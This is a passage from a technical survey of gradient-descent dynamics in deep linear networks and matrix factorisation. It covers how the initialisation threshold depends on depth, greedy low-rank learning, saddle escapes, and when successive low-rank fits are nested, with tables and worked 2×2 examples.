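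This is what they mean when they summarise the required initialisation as exponentially small at depth 2 and only polynomially small at greater depths. They are describing how the threshold shrinks as the two targets approach each other, not how it depends on the size of the matrix or the number of components. As $r$ approaches 1, the three-layer threshold shrinks like $(r-1)^3$ and the four-layer threshold like $(r-1)^2$. Halving the gap between close targets therefore divides the three-layer threshold by about eight, whereas it roughly squares the two-layer threshold, which is already tiny.

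The table gives the bounds for $s=0.1$, $f=0.9$ and a smaller target of 1. Setting the two integrals equal and solving gives the exact thresholds.

| Ratio $r$ | Layers | Lower bound | Exact threshold | Upper bound | Each weight at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $3\times10^{-14}$ | $6.9\times10^{-4}$ | $7\times10^{-3}$ | 0.026 |
| 2 | 3 | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0145 | 0.0146 | 0.24 |
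| 2 | 4 | $8.3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 2 | $3\times10^{-101}$ | $3.5\times10^{-21}$ | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ | $6\times10^{-11}$ |
| 1.1 | 3 | $9.7\times10^{-8}$ | $9.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.045 |
| 1.1 | 4 | $9.8\times10^{-6}$ | $6.7\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-3}$ | 0.16 |

For two layers and close targets, the bounds are about 90 orders of magnitude apart, so they determine little beyond the form of the dependence. For three layers, the lower bound is too strict by a factor of roughly 200 at $r=2$ and 950 at $r=1.1$, while the upper bound is within ten per cent of the exact value.

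That closeness is partly luck. The last step in the published derivation of the upper bound for $N\ge3$ wrongly drops a term, which can make the bound too low. With three layers, $f=0.8$ and targets of 2 and 1, a run that starts at 0.016 passes the test, although the stated maximum is 0.0146. Restoring the term changes the constant but not the power of $r-1$, so the contrast between two-layer and deeper models still holds.

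Gissin and colleagues plotted the solutions for targets 12, 6, 4 and 3 at several depths. A smaller initialisation visibly separated the phases in the deeper models but made little difference with two layers.

### Beyond full observation

The equation above treats each component separately, which is exact only under full observation. Li and colleagues analysed a symmetric matrix under a more general loss. In their results, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two largest eigenvalues of the negative gradient at the zero matrix. Under full observation, these are the two largest targets.

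For depth $N\ge3$ and an end-to-end matrix initialised at $\alpha I$, training provably has a well-defined limit as $\alpha\to0$ if time is measured from $T=\alpha^{-(1-2/N)}/((N-2)\mu_1)$, the waiting time of the first component. From then on, the matrix follows the rank-1 path of greedy low-rank learning's first phase.

A second result gives the matrix's distance from rank 1 during this phase. The part beyond the first component is of order $\alpha^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$ with two layers and at most of order $\alpha$ with more. These are the same powers as in the leakage formulas, but here they apply to losses that couple the components. The constant multiplying $\alpha$ can be large, and is 1,000 in the three-layer example with targets 1 and 0.9.

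Their experiment compared factorisations with two, three and four layers on a rank-3 target, using initialisations of different sizes. The deeper factorisations found low-rank solutions when the end-to-end matrix started at a practical size, around $10^{-3}$, whereas the two-layer one needed a much smaller start. This is better evidence about what happens in practice than the theorem, which describes only the limit of vanishing $\alpha$.

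Gissin and colleagues compared models of different depths on matrix sensing with fewer measurements than matrix entries. They drew Gaussian weights with a variance chosen so that the singular values of the end-to-end matrix started at about $10^{-4}$. The one-layer model failed to recover the rank-4 target, since all five singular values they tracked ended up nonzero. The deeper models learned in phases even though the theory no longer applied exactly.

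### The scale of the weights and the scale of the product

Both groups measure the initialisation scale by the end-to-end matrix, while other work measures it by the individual weights. The choice affects any comparison between depths. If each layer starts at $\varepsilon$ times the identity, the end-to-end matrix starts at $\alpha=\varepsilon^N$, so adding a layer without changing the weights also shrinks the product. The next table again uses targets 1 and 0.9, and gives the leakage when the larger component reaches 0.9.

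| Layers | Each weight | End-to-end matrix | Leakage | Larger is half-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.60 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | $9.9\times10^{-4}$ | 99 |
| 4 | 0.032 | $10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 500 |
| 4 | 0.01 | $10^{-8}$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | 5,000 |

Going from three layers to four cuts leakage a thousandfold when the initial weights are fixed at 0.01, but most of that improvement comes from the smaller product of the weights. When the product is fixed at $10^{-6}$, the extra layer cuts leakage tenfold.

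Smaller initialisations take longer to train. Jacot and colleagues found that leaving the saddle at the origin takes time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with two layers and $\varepsilon^{-(N-2)}$ with $N > 2$ layers, where $\varepsilon$ is the initialisation scale. Near the origin, multiplying every weight by $\varepsilon$ multiplies the gradient by $\varepsilon^{N-1}$ but the distance to cover only by $\varepsilon$. Training therefore follows a scaled-down copy of the same path but takes $\varepsilon^{-(N-2)}$ times as long. With two layers this factor is 1, and the escape time grows only logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because the weights grow exponentially.

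In actual gradient descent, the wait is measured in steps. Gissin and colleagues show that no component overshoots its target if the step size stays below a certain limit. At that limit, the four-layer run with weights of 0.01 needs about 20,000 steps for its first component to get halfway to its target. With weights of 0.001, it would need about two million. Wendin and Altafini warn that such plateaus can lead people to stop training too early.

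A network can learn something useful while its loss is still flat. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) proves that a deep linear network can already assign the same classes as the full least-squares solution when its outputs and the change in its loss are still vanishingly small.

For the same quality of separation, a deep model takes about as long to train as a shallow one. When each model starts at its own threshold for targets 1.1 and 1, as in the first table, the smaller component is half-way at time 23.5 with two layers, 21.3 with three and 19.0 with four. The deeper models reach this separation from much larger weights, 0.045 with three layers and 0.16 with four, compared with $6\times10^{-11}$ with two. The long waits arise when a deep model starts from weights much smaller than it needs.

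### Small gains after the third layer

The exponent $N/(N-2)$ is 3 at depth 3, 2 at depth 4 and approaches 1 as the depth grows. For targets 1.1 and 1, moving from two layers to three raises the threshold by a factor of about $10^{16}$. A fourth layer raises it by another factor of 7, and all further layers together raise it by a factor of about 11, to a limit of 0.0074.

Experimental results are consistent with this. Li and colleagues saw only small gains from adding further layers. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) simulated 20×20 matrix completion at several depths, and even its shallowest model, with three layers, was strongly biased towards low rank.

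Extra depth can still make it easier to choose when to stop training. *Implicit Sparse Regularization* (2021) studied sparse regression with diagonal networks, where training must stop after the useful features have grown and before the others do. Under mild conditions, the guaranteed window for stopping widens with depth if the initialisation and step size stay the same. At any fixed depth above 2, it also widens as the initialisation shrinks.

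### Starts that are not multiples of the identity

So far every component has started at the same value, and most proofs for deep models rely on a similar condition. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives explicit time intervals in which the end-to-end matrix is close to the best approximation of a given rank, but only when every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity. Min and Vidal derived their windows for more general starts using the closed-form solution for two layers, and deeper models have no comparable closed form.

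Unequal starting values can disrupt the order of learning more in deep models than in two-layer ones. In an aligned or diagonal network, a component with target $\mu_i$ that starts at $\alpha_i$ takes off at a time proportional to $\alpha_i^{-(1-2/N)}/\mu_i$. Suppose a four-layer network has targets 2 and 1, and the weaker component starts at nine times the value of the stronger one. The weaker component then takes off in two thirds of the time, although its individual weights are only 1.7 times as large, because each component is the product of four weights. Scaling down the whole initialisation multiplies both times by the same factor, so the weaker component takes off first at every scale. In a two-layer model, a small enough initialisation would restore the usual order. Li and colleagues give a four-layer counterexample with unequal starts, and note that the dynamics for general starts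 are more complicated.

In a two-layer model, repeating a run at a smaller initialisation scale shows whether a gap between phases comes from the data, because a gap caused by the data grows and one caused only by unequal starts stays the same. By the same formula, both kinds of gap grow in models with three or more layers, so growth no longer shows that the data caused the gap. Repeating the run from different random starts is a better check for these models.

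In fully connected networks, unlike diagonal ones, the singular vectors can turn. If such a network starts to grow along a weaker direction, turning the first and last layers slightly towards the strongest direction makes the loss fall faster, so growth along the weaker direction is unstable. Jacot and colleagues proved a result of this kind for Gaussian initial weights, without assuming balance. As the initial weights shrink to zero, the network leaves the origin along the strongest direction, provided that the gradient there has a unique largest singular value.

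They prove that this happens with probability 1 for up to three layers, but only with probability at least ½ for more. They conjecture that the probability is always 1, but beyond three layers they could not rule out training getting stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. Their theorem covers only the first escape and does not bound leakage at a finite scale. For deep networks with random starts, the evidence for the polynomial dependence on the gap between targets therefore comes from experiments and the aligned calculation.

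The end-to-end matrix of a product of random layers can also start with unequal singular values. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) studies products of random layers in which fixed gates switch some units off, a simplified model of a ReLU network. Before training, the singular values of such a product spread further apart as depth increases. If the layers also align, each singular value follows an equation like the one for deep linear networks, up to a multiplicative factor. However, the derivation assumes, but does not prove, that the spread and alignment persist during training.

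## How does gradient descent choose the next component?

When the initial weights are small, training first grows the component along which the loss falls fastest at zero weights. Once the model has fitted this component, training stalls at a saddle. The gradient there reflects only the remaining error, so training usually leaves along a new steepest direction. This cycle repeats until no direction lowers the loss. However, a component that grew quickly in an earlier phase can already be large enough to emerge before the one with the steepest gradient.

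### Power iteration near zero

Li and colleagues study the symmetric two-layer model $W=UU^\top$ with any smooth convex loss $f(W)$. Gradient flow on $\tfrac12 f$ gives

$$\dot U = -\nabla f(UU^\top)\,U.$$

In matrix sensing, the negative gradient is the sum of the measurement matrices $A_i$, each multiplied by its current error $y_i-\langle A_i,W\rangle$. In matrix completion, it is the matrix of remaining errors, with zeros where the entries are hidden.

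While $U$ is tiny, the gradient hardly differs from its value at zero. Let $Q=-\nabla f(0)$ have eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ and eigenvectors $v_1, v_2,\dots$. Then $\dot U \approx QU$, and so

$$U(t) \approx \sum_i e^{\mu_i t}\, v_i v_i^\top U(0).$$

This is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the part of $U$ along $v_1$ grows relative to the part along $v_2$ by a factor of $e$ per unit of time, or about 22,000 after ten units. In $W$, the entry that links directions $i$ and $j$ grows at the rate $\mu_i+\mu_j$, so $v_1v_1^\top$ grows fastest, at $2\mu_1$. If the initialisation is small enough, $W$ is nearly rank-1 by the time it is large enough to affect the loss.

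The same reasoning applies to rectangular matrices $UV^\top$. Stacking $U$ on top of $V$ turns the problem into a symmetric one, in which the top eigenvector corresponds to the top pair of singular vectors of the negative gradient.

Power iteration can change a classifier's accuracy while the loss is still flat. *The Accuracy Well* studies two-layer linear classifiers with isotropic inputs and targets $s_j$. Averaged over random starts, the singular values of the still tiny end-to-end matrix are proportional to $\sinh(2s_j\tau)$ at time $\tau$. This is close to $2s_j\tau$ at first, so the components are in the right proportions and the network can already classify well. For targets 2 and 1, the ratio of the two singular values then climbs from 2 to about 55 at $\tau=2$. The top component now dominates the predictions, so accuracy often drops until the other components catch up. In an extreme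 case, where a sufficiently wide network learns a random map between symbols, accuracy during training provably goes to 100%, then 0, then back to 100% in the limit of many symbols.

### Greedy low-rank learning, step by step

GLRL replaces the slow escape from each saddle with a direct calculation of the escape direction:

1. Start with $W=0$ and a factor $U$ that has no columns.
2. Find the top eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $-\nabla f(W)$. If it is zero or negative, stop.
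3. Otherwise, take the unit eigenvector $u$ that belongs to $\lambda$ and append $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,u$ to $U$ as a new column, with $\varepsilon$ very small.
4. Run gradient descent on all columns of $U$, old and new, until it reaches a stationary point. Set $W=UU^\top$ and return to step 2.

For a convex loss, the stopping test is exact, because a stationary $W$ minimises $f$ over all symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues if and only if $-\nabla f(W)$ has no positive eigenvalue. If $-\nabla f(W)$ does have a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$, adding the new column lowers the training loss $\tfrac12f$ by about $\varepsilon\lambda/2$.

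At a stationary point, $\nabla f(W)\,U=0$. The existing columns of $U$ therefore lie in the null space of the gradient, and any direction with a positive eigenvalue is orthogonal to all of them. So each new column starts out orthogonal to the existing ones.

This is guaranteed only when GLRL adds the column, because step 4 refits every factor in every phase and can change the length and direction of the old columns. Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit and Greedy Efficient Component Optimization choose $u$ in the same way. Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit readjusts only coefficients. Greedy Efficient Component Optimization adjusts the coefficients of all products $u_iu_j^\top$, so it can rotate its components within the space they already span but cannot move them out of it. Li and colleagues compared GLRL with Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of its entries visible. GLRL recovered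 the matrix fully, while Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit had difficulty with both three and ten components.

Under full observation, the remaining error after the first phase is $W^*-\mu_1v_1v_1^\top$. Its top eigenvector is $v_2$, so the column already learned can stay as it is. With partial data, the gradient depends on the error only through the measurements, and the next direction need not be a singular vector of $W^*$. Gissin and colleagues describe each well-separated phase as finding the optimal solution of its rank, but in general the theory of GLRL supports only the weaker claim that each phase ends at a local minimiser for its rank.

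### When gradient flow follows the greedy path

Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow from a vanishing start follows GLRL's first phase. They assume that the top eigenvalue of $Q$ is positive and unique, so that $\mu_1>\max(\mu_2,0)$. They also assume that the starting matrices $W_\alpha$ keep a fixed positive share along $v_1v_1^\top$ as they shrink to zero:

$$\langle W_\alpha, v_1v_1^\top\rangle \ge q\,\|W_\alpha\|_F \quad\text{for some } q>0.$$

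This condition is called positive alignment. It holds, for example, if $W_\alpha$ is a shrinking multiple of the identity.

Their Theorem 5.6 measures time from $\frac{1}{2\mu_1}\ln\frac{1}{\langle W_\alpha,v_1v_1^\top\rangle}$, which removes the growing wait at the origin. At any fixed time $t$ on this clock, the distance between gradient flow and the limiting path of GLRL's first phase is at most

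$$C\,\|W_\alpha\|_F^{\,\gamma/(2\mu_1+\gamma)}, \qquad \gamma=\mu_1-\mu_2.$$

The exponent in the theorem comes from balancing two errors. Suppose the linear approximation applies until $W$ reaches size $\delta$. The nonlinear terms it neglects contribute a relative error of about $\delta$. By then, power iteration has reduced the unwanted directions, relative to $v_1v_1^\top$, by a factor of about $(\|W_\alpha\|_F/\delta)^{\gamma/(2\mu_1)}$. The two errors are equal when $\delta$ is $\|W_\alpha\|_F$ raised to this exponent.

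The restriction to a fixed time matters because GLRL's first phase ends at a rank-1 matrix $W_1$ and stays there, while gradient flow eventually leaves $W_1$ unless it already minimises the loss. Li and colleagues show that every stationary point of the factorised loss is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, meaning one with a direction of negative curvature. From a random start, gradient flow converges to a strict saddle with probability 0.

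Theorem 5.11 describes how gradient flow leaves such a point. Let $W$ be a stationary point, and let $v_1$ now be the top eigenvector of $-\nabla f(W)$. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- $W$ is a local minimiser of $f$ among matrices of rank at most $r$, for some $r\geq 1$, but not a minimiser over all ranks.
- The top eigenvalue of $-\nabla f(W)$ is unique.
- As the start shrinks, gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to $W$ at some time, and its displacement from $W$ has positive alignment with $v_1v_1^\top$.

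After a suitable delay, gradient flow follows GLRL's next phase. Applying the theorem at one saddle after another gives the whole path from zero to a minimiser. However, Li and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that gradient flow approaches each later saddle with positive alignment. They expect these conditions to hold generically and leave the justification to future work.

A small completion problem shows why $W$ must be a local minimiser at its rank. Suppose only the diagonal entries of a symmetric 2×2 matrix, 2 and 1, are visible. GLRL first learns the 2, then adds a column for the 1, and ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. But its first stopping point is not a local minimiser among rank-1 matrices, because tilting the column slightly towards the second coordinate lowers the loss. Under gradient flow, each row of $U$ keeps its starting direction and only changes length,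 so the hidden entry ends at $\sqrt2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two starting rows. However small the initialisation, different random starts lead to different matrices, so no single greedy path can describe them all.

### How small the start must be with two layers

Li and colleagues tested the equivalence on a 20×20 symmetric matrix of rank 3, where each entry was visible with probability 30%. They ran two-layer gradient descent from 20 random starts at each of six scales, with the norm of the starting end-to-end matrix ranging from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-96}$. Throughout training, they measured the distance from gradient descent's current matrix to the nearest point on GLRL's greedy path. Gradient descent came closer to that path when the starting norm was smaller.

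The eigenvalues help explain why they went down to such extreme values. The true matrix had eigenvalues of 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31. But early training depends on the visible entries, and the top two eigenvalues of the negative gradient at zero were 6.23 and 5.41. Hiding entries raised the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first from 0.51 to 0.87.

With these values, the two-layer leakage formula gives an exponent of $1-5.41/6.23\approx0.13$, and Theorem 5.6 gives one of about 0.062 for the distance to the greedy path. The next table shows the starting norm raised to each exponent. These powers are scaling factors for the first phase, each multiplied by an unknown constant, and are not measured errors.

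| Norm of the starting matrix | Upper limit on each weight | Leakage factor | Factor in Theorem 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.032 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.033 |
| $10^{-48}$ | $10^{-24}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0011 |
| $10^{-96}$ | $10^{-48}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ | $1.2\times10^{-6}$ |

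Reducing leakage tenfold requires shrinking the starting matrix by a factor of about $10^{7.6}$. The theorem's bound requires a factor of about $10^{16}$ for the same reduction. In a two-layer model, each later phase increases the leakage by raising it to another power below 1. For deeper models, Li and colleagues conjecture that each later phase only multiplies the leakage by a constant.

The smallest initialisation in the experiment has weights too small to store in single precision, so it tests the limit theorem more than it resembles ordinary training. The increase in training time is moderate, since the first wait at $10^{-96}$ is only about 32 times as long as at $10^{-3}$. GLRL can compute the limiting path with less computation. Li and colleagues found that starting from a small multiple of $v_1v_1^\top$ came orders of magnitude closer to this path than a random start of the same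 size. The random start also contains all the unwanted directions, which power iteration must first suppress.

### Components with a head start

Positive alignment holds at the second saddle in the simplest case, a fully observed two-layer model with targets 2 and 1 and a generic initialisation of size $\alpha$. Let $\ell=\ln(1/\alpha)$. In the closed-form solution of Min and Vidal, the model learns the first component at about time $\ell/4$ and the second at about $\ell/2$. Between these times, the error in the first component shrinks like $e^{-4t}/\alpha$, the entry that mixes the two directions shrinks like $e^{-t}$, and the second component grows like $\alpha e^{2t}$. The second component becomes the largest of the three at about $\ell/3$, so the displacement from the saddle points along the next direction for the last two thirds of the plateau, as the theorem requires.

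The assumption can fail when fitting one component changes the gradients of others. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* gives the exact selection rule for a two-layer diagonal network as the initialisation scale $\alpha$ approaches zero. With time measured in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, an inactive feature can become active only once the negative gradient of its weight, added up over time from the start of training, reaches 1 or −1. This total depends on all earlier phases, so the feature with the largest current gradient need not come next.

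For example, suppose three features A, B and C have unit variance and initial negative gradients of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. A and B have correlation 0.6, and C is uncorrelated with both. A becomes active at time 1, when its accumulated gradient reaches the threshold of 1 and the totals for B and C are 0.9 and 0.5. Fitting A lowers B's gradient to 0.3 and leaves C's at 0.5. C now has the larger gradient, but B's total is only 0.1 below the threshold, so B becomes active first, at time 1.33. C follows at time 2.

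The same thing can happen in a matrix problem. An example is a symmetric 3×3 matrix with the three feature weights on its diagonal, where the data also determine that the off-diagonal entries are zero. Once A is fitted, the negative gradient has eigenvalue 0.5 for C and 0.3 for B, so GLRL adds C. Gradient flow from $\alpha I$ adds B first, however small $\alpha$ is, because by the time A emerges, B has grown to about $\alpha^{0.1}$ and C only to about $\alpha^{0.5}$. The stopping point is a local minimiser at rank 1 and the negative gradient there has a unique top eigenvalue, but positive alignment with C fails. Both methods end at the same matrix, because only one matrix fits the data, but they pass different saddles before reaching it.

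GLRL misses this because it starts each new column afresh at size $\sqrt\varepsilon$. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a greedy algorithm for two-layer networks that tracks the progress units make before they become active. It calls hidden units near zero dormant and defines a unit's utility as the correlation between its output and the remaining error. Each dormant unit turns towards higher utility while its utility accumulates. When the total reaches a threshold set by the unit's starting size, the unit becomes active and the algorithm retrains all active units together. The other dormant units keep the sizes and directions they have reached. Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches gradient flow for two-layer diagonal networks in the limit of vanishing initialisation, but a general proof remains open.

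Martin and colleagues argue that in two-layer linear networks, one fixed matrix determines the order of learning in advance when the inputs are isotropic, but the order may depend on the path training takes when the inputs have general correlations.

### The first escape in deeper networks

With three or more layers, the gradient of the weights near zero is no longer linear, so ordinary power iteration does not apply. Jacot and colleagues compare escape speeds instead. Let $C(W)$ be a convex loss, $s_1$ the largest singular value of its gradient at zero and $\rho$ the norm of all the weights together. Near the origin, the norm of an $N$-layer network can grow no faster than

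$$\dot\rho = s^*\rho^{\,N-1}, \qquad s^*=N^{-(N-2)/2}\,s_1.$$

The weights grow fastest when every layer has rank 1, all layers have the same norm, neighbouring layers are aligned, and the first and last layers match the top singular vectors of the negative gradient. The top singular direction is therefore the fastest way out of the origin at any depth.

This is the basis of their Theorem 2, the first-escape result for Gaussian weights from the previous section. The theorem also shows that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the network leaves the origin along the path of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, embedded in the full network by a rotation of its hidden layers.

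Symmetry explains why the guaranteed probability beyond three layers is ½. Flipping the sign of one layer flips the sign of the leading term in the loss, so half of all small random starts have a lower loss than the origin. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so these starts cannot end at the origin or at a saddle connected to it, but the question remains open for the other half.

### From the first saddle to the last

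Their Conjecture 3 extends this picture to the whole of training. Under the conjecture, as the initialisation scale goes to zero, gradient flow approaches, with probability 1, a chain of paths between critical points. The $k$-th path follows a network with $k$ units per hidden layer, embedded in the full network, and ends at a local minimum for that width. In an experiment with a four-layer network and a partly observed 10×10 matrix of rank 3, the loss had three plateaus, which matched the saddles on the path of a similar greedy algorithm.

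Jacot and colleagues explain why their proof stops after the first escape. At the origin, the Gaussian weights almost surely avoid exceptional starting directions (or do so with probability at least ½ in networks with more than three layers). At the next saddle, however, earlier training determines the direction of approach, which could be a bad one. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this problem but change the algorithm.

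The other reason applies only to networks with more than two layers. At the origin, all derivatives of the loss below order $N$ are zero. At a rank-1 saddle, the loss curves upwards along directions that change the component already fitted, and training can escape only through directions where the second derivative is zero. The loss along these flat directions resembles the loss near the origin, but the curvature in the other directions complicates the analysis.

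Later work has proved the full sequence for several simpler models. For two-layer linear networks with isotropic inputs and a structured random start, Martin and colleagues derive the sequence from a closed-form solution and check that each intermediate limit is a strict saddle. In *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, Jin, Li and colleagues study matrix sensing, where the matrix is not fully observed. They prove that with nearly isotropic measurements, gradient descent learns solutions of increasing rank until it recovers the true matrix.

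*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) determines the complete training path for a diagonal model that uses products of three or more factors to learn a tensor, an array with more than two indices. Random differences between the tiny starting values affect which part of the model learns which part of the target. This assignment is a greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the best remaining pair and removes both members from later choices.

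The later escapes are still unproved for fully connected linear networks with three or more layers and Gaussian initialisation. *The Accuracy Well* notes that existing convergence results do not rule out such a network ending at a critical point whose rank is too low. It proves the later recovery only for initialisations whose layers are already aligned with the target.

Two papers address the danger of getting stuck. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in polynomial time, given certain conditions on the target and an extra term in the loss that keeps the layers balanced. This settles only part of the conjecture, because training could reach the minimum without visiting the saddles in greedy order. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025)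 studies when gradient flow avoids saddles with vanishing second derivatives. It conjectures that, for a broad class of these saddles, the set of starting points that lead to them has zero volume. If true, this would have many applications to linear networks.

Researchers have also studied the later saddles of homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. These include deep linear networks and many nonlinear ones. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) follows gradient flow from the origin to the first saddle it meets, but does not establish how it escapes that saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) analyses gradient flow that starts close to a later saddle, where some of the weights are zero. Joining the two analyses would require a proof that training from the origin approaches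 the later saddle in a suitable direction. The lack of such a proof is the first of the two gaps that Jacot and colleagues identified.

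## Why can every singular value and vector change when a new rank becomes available?

A rank-1 model has to fit all the data with a single component, so that component is often a compromise. When a second component joins, gradient descent keeps training all the weights, and the first component changes if the second can't correct the first one's errors alone. This depends on whether the best fits are nested, meaning that the best fit of rank $k+1$ is the best fit of rank $k$ plus one extra term.

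| Data | Best fit of rank $k+1$ | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Rank-$k$ fit plus an orthogonal term | All earlier singular values and vectors |
| Regression with correlated inputs | Rank-$k$ fit plus a term in a new output direction | The earlier terms, but not the ordinary singular values and vectors |
| General sensing or completion | A new fit | Nothing is guaranteed |

### Isotropic data

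When every entry of $W^*=\sum_r\mu_r u_rv_r^\top$ is observed, its best rank-$k$ fit is the sum of the $k$ terms with the largest singular values. The remaining error is orthogonal to these terms, so a new component can reduce it without changing the old ones.

*Weighted Low-Rank Approximations* (Srebro and Jaakkola, 2003) shows that when all entries of the target are weighted equally, every stationary point of the factorised loss is built from the target's singular components. If the singular values are distinct, a stationary point that includes a weaker component but omits a stronger one is a saddle.

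The same separation holds at any depth. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) considers layers that are diagonal in matching bases, with the outermost bases taken from the target. Each layer's gradient is then diagonal in the same bases, even if the layers are not balanced. According to *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025), a step along such a gradient leaves the singular vectors unchanged, apart from their signs and order. If the layers start unaligned, the vectors can still rotate as they converge, but learning the second component does not change the directions to which the first one converges.

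### Two targets with the same rank-1 fit

A 2×2 example shows how little the data need to differ for nesting to fail. Both targets are symmetric, and the model is $W=UU^\top$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4.5&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}4.5&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

For target A, the loss is half the sum of squared errors over all four entries. For target B, the squared error of entry (2,2) counts half as much as the others.

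In A, the eigenvalues have sum 7.5 and product 12.5, so they are 5 and 2.5. The top eigenvector points along $(2,1)$, at 26.6 degrees from the first axis. The first phase therefore ends at

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In B, the negative gradient at zero is B with its last entry halved, and its top eigenvector lies at 22.5 degrees. GLRL starts its first column $(x,y)$ in that direction and trains it until

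$$(4.5-x^2)\,x+(1-xy)\,y=0,\qquad (1-xy)\,x+\tfrac12(5-y^2)\,y=0.$$

Setting $t=y/x$ and eliminating $x$ gives $(2t-1)(t^3+4)=0$. The solution $t=\tfrac12$ is the column $(2,1)$, which gives $W_1$ again. The other solution, $t\approx-1.59$, is a saddle even among rank-1 matrices. Both entries of the column start positive and stay positive, because the gradient would push either one back up if it reached zero. The first phase in B therefore also ends at $W_1$, the best rank-1 fit for both targets.

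The negative gradient at $W_1$ is the same in both problems:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Entry (2,2) has an error of 2 with weight 1 in run A and an error of 4 with weight 1/2 in run B, so it contributes 2 to the gradient in both. The matrix has eigenvalue 0 along $(2,1)$, which confirms that the old column is stationary. It has eigenvalue 2.5 along $(1,-2)$, and both runs leave the saddle in this direction at the same initial speed.

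Each run then ends at its target. As soon as it leaves $W_1$, its loss is below that of every rank-1 stationary point, and at a full-rank stationary point the gradient is zero, so $W$ equals the target. In B, the eigenvalues sum to 9.5 and multiply to 21.5, so they are $(9.5\pm\sqrt{4.25})/2$. The top eigenvector points along $(1,1.28)$.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue after the first phase | 5 | 5 |
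| Direction of its vector | 26.6° | 26.6° |
| Top eigenvalue after the second phase | 5 | 5.78 |
| Direction of its vector | 26.6° | 52.0° |
| Second eigenvalue | 2.5 | 3.72 |

The difference lies in the errors that the rank-1 fit leaves behind:

$$A-W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B-W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\-1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The error in A has rank 1, so one added term can correct it. The error in B has rank 2, so correcting it also requires changing the old component. This difference is not visible at the saddle, because both runs have the same matrix, gradient and escape direction there.

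Gradient flow started from a vanishingly small multiple of the identity approaches the same two stationary points. A rank-1 saddle of a 2×2 problem has only one escape direction, so no competing component can start out ahead.

### The force on an old component

Let $v$ be the unit vector along $(1,-2)$, and suppose that the new column has so far added $s\,vv^\top$ to $W_1$. In A, the negative gradient has shrunk to $(2.5-s)\,vv^\top$. It is still zero along $(2,1)$, so the old column feels no force. In B, the half weight at entry (2,2) means that the gradient there falls more slowly, and the negative gradient becomes

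$$(2.5-s)\,vv^\top+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.4\,s\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by the old column $(2,1)$ gives a force of $(0,\,0.4s)$. This force raises the column's second entry, which turns the column towards the second axis. The force is zero at the saddle and grows in proportion to the new component.

The same calculation works for any set of measurements $A_i$ with squared loss. A new component of size $s$ along $v$ changes the negative gradient by $-sH$, where

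$$H=\sum_i\langle A_i,vv^\top\rangle A_i.$$

With isotropic data, $H$ is a multiple of $vv^\top$, and its product with any old vector is zero because $v$ is orthogonal to all of them. In matrix completion, $H$ is $vv^\top$ with zeros in the hidden positions. Zeroing these entries usually makes the product nonzero, so the new component exerts a force on the old ones.

Arora and colleagues derived equations for how singular vectors turn under gradient flow from a balanced start. In the symmetric two-layer model, with $G$ as the negative gradient, component $i$ turns towards component $j$ at the speed

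$$\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{\sigma_i-\sigma_j}\;u_i^\top G\,u_j.$$

Two old components with similar singular values can rotate quickly in their shared plane, even under a weak force. This is one reason a new component can change several old ones at once.

The singular vectors stay fixed only if every such cross term is zero, which means they are also singular vectors of the gradient. In matrix-completion experiments, Arora and colleagues found that the diagonal terms $u_i^\top Gv_i$ dominated the cross terms as long as the singular values were changing. The components therefore roughly followed the gradient's singular vectors, which can also change whenever a new component is added.

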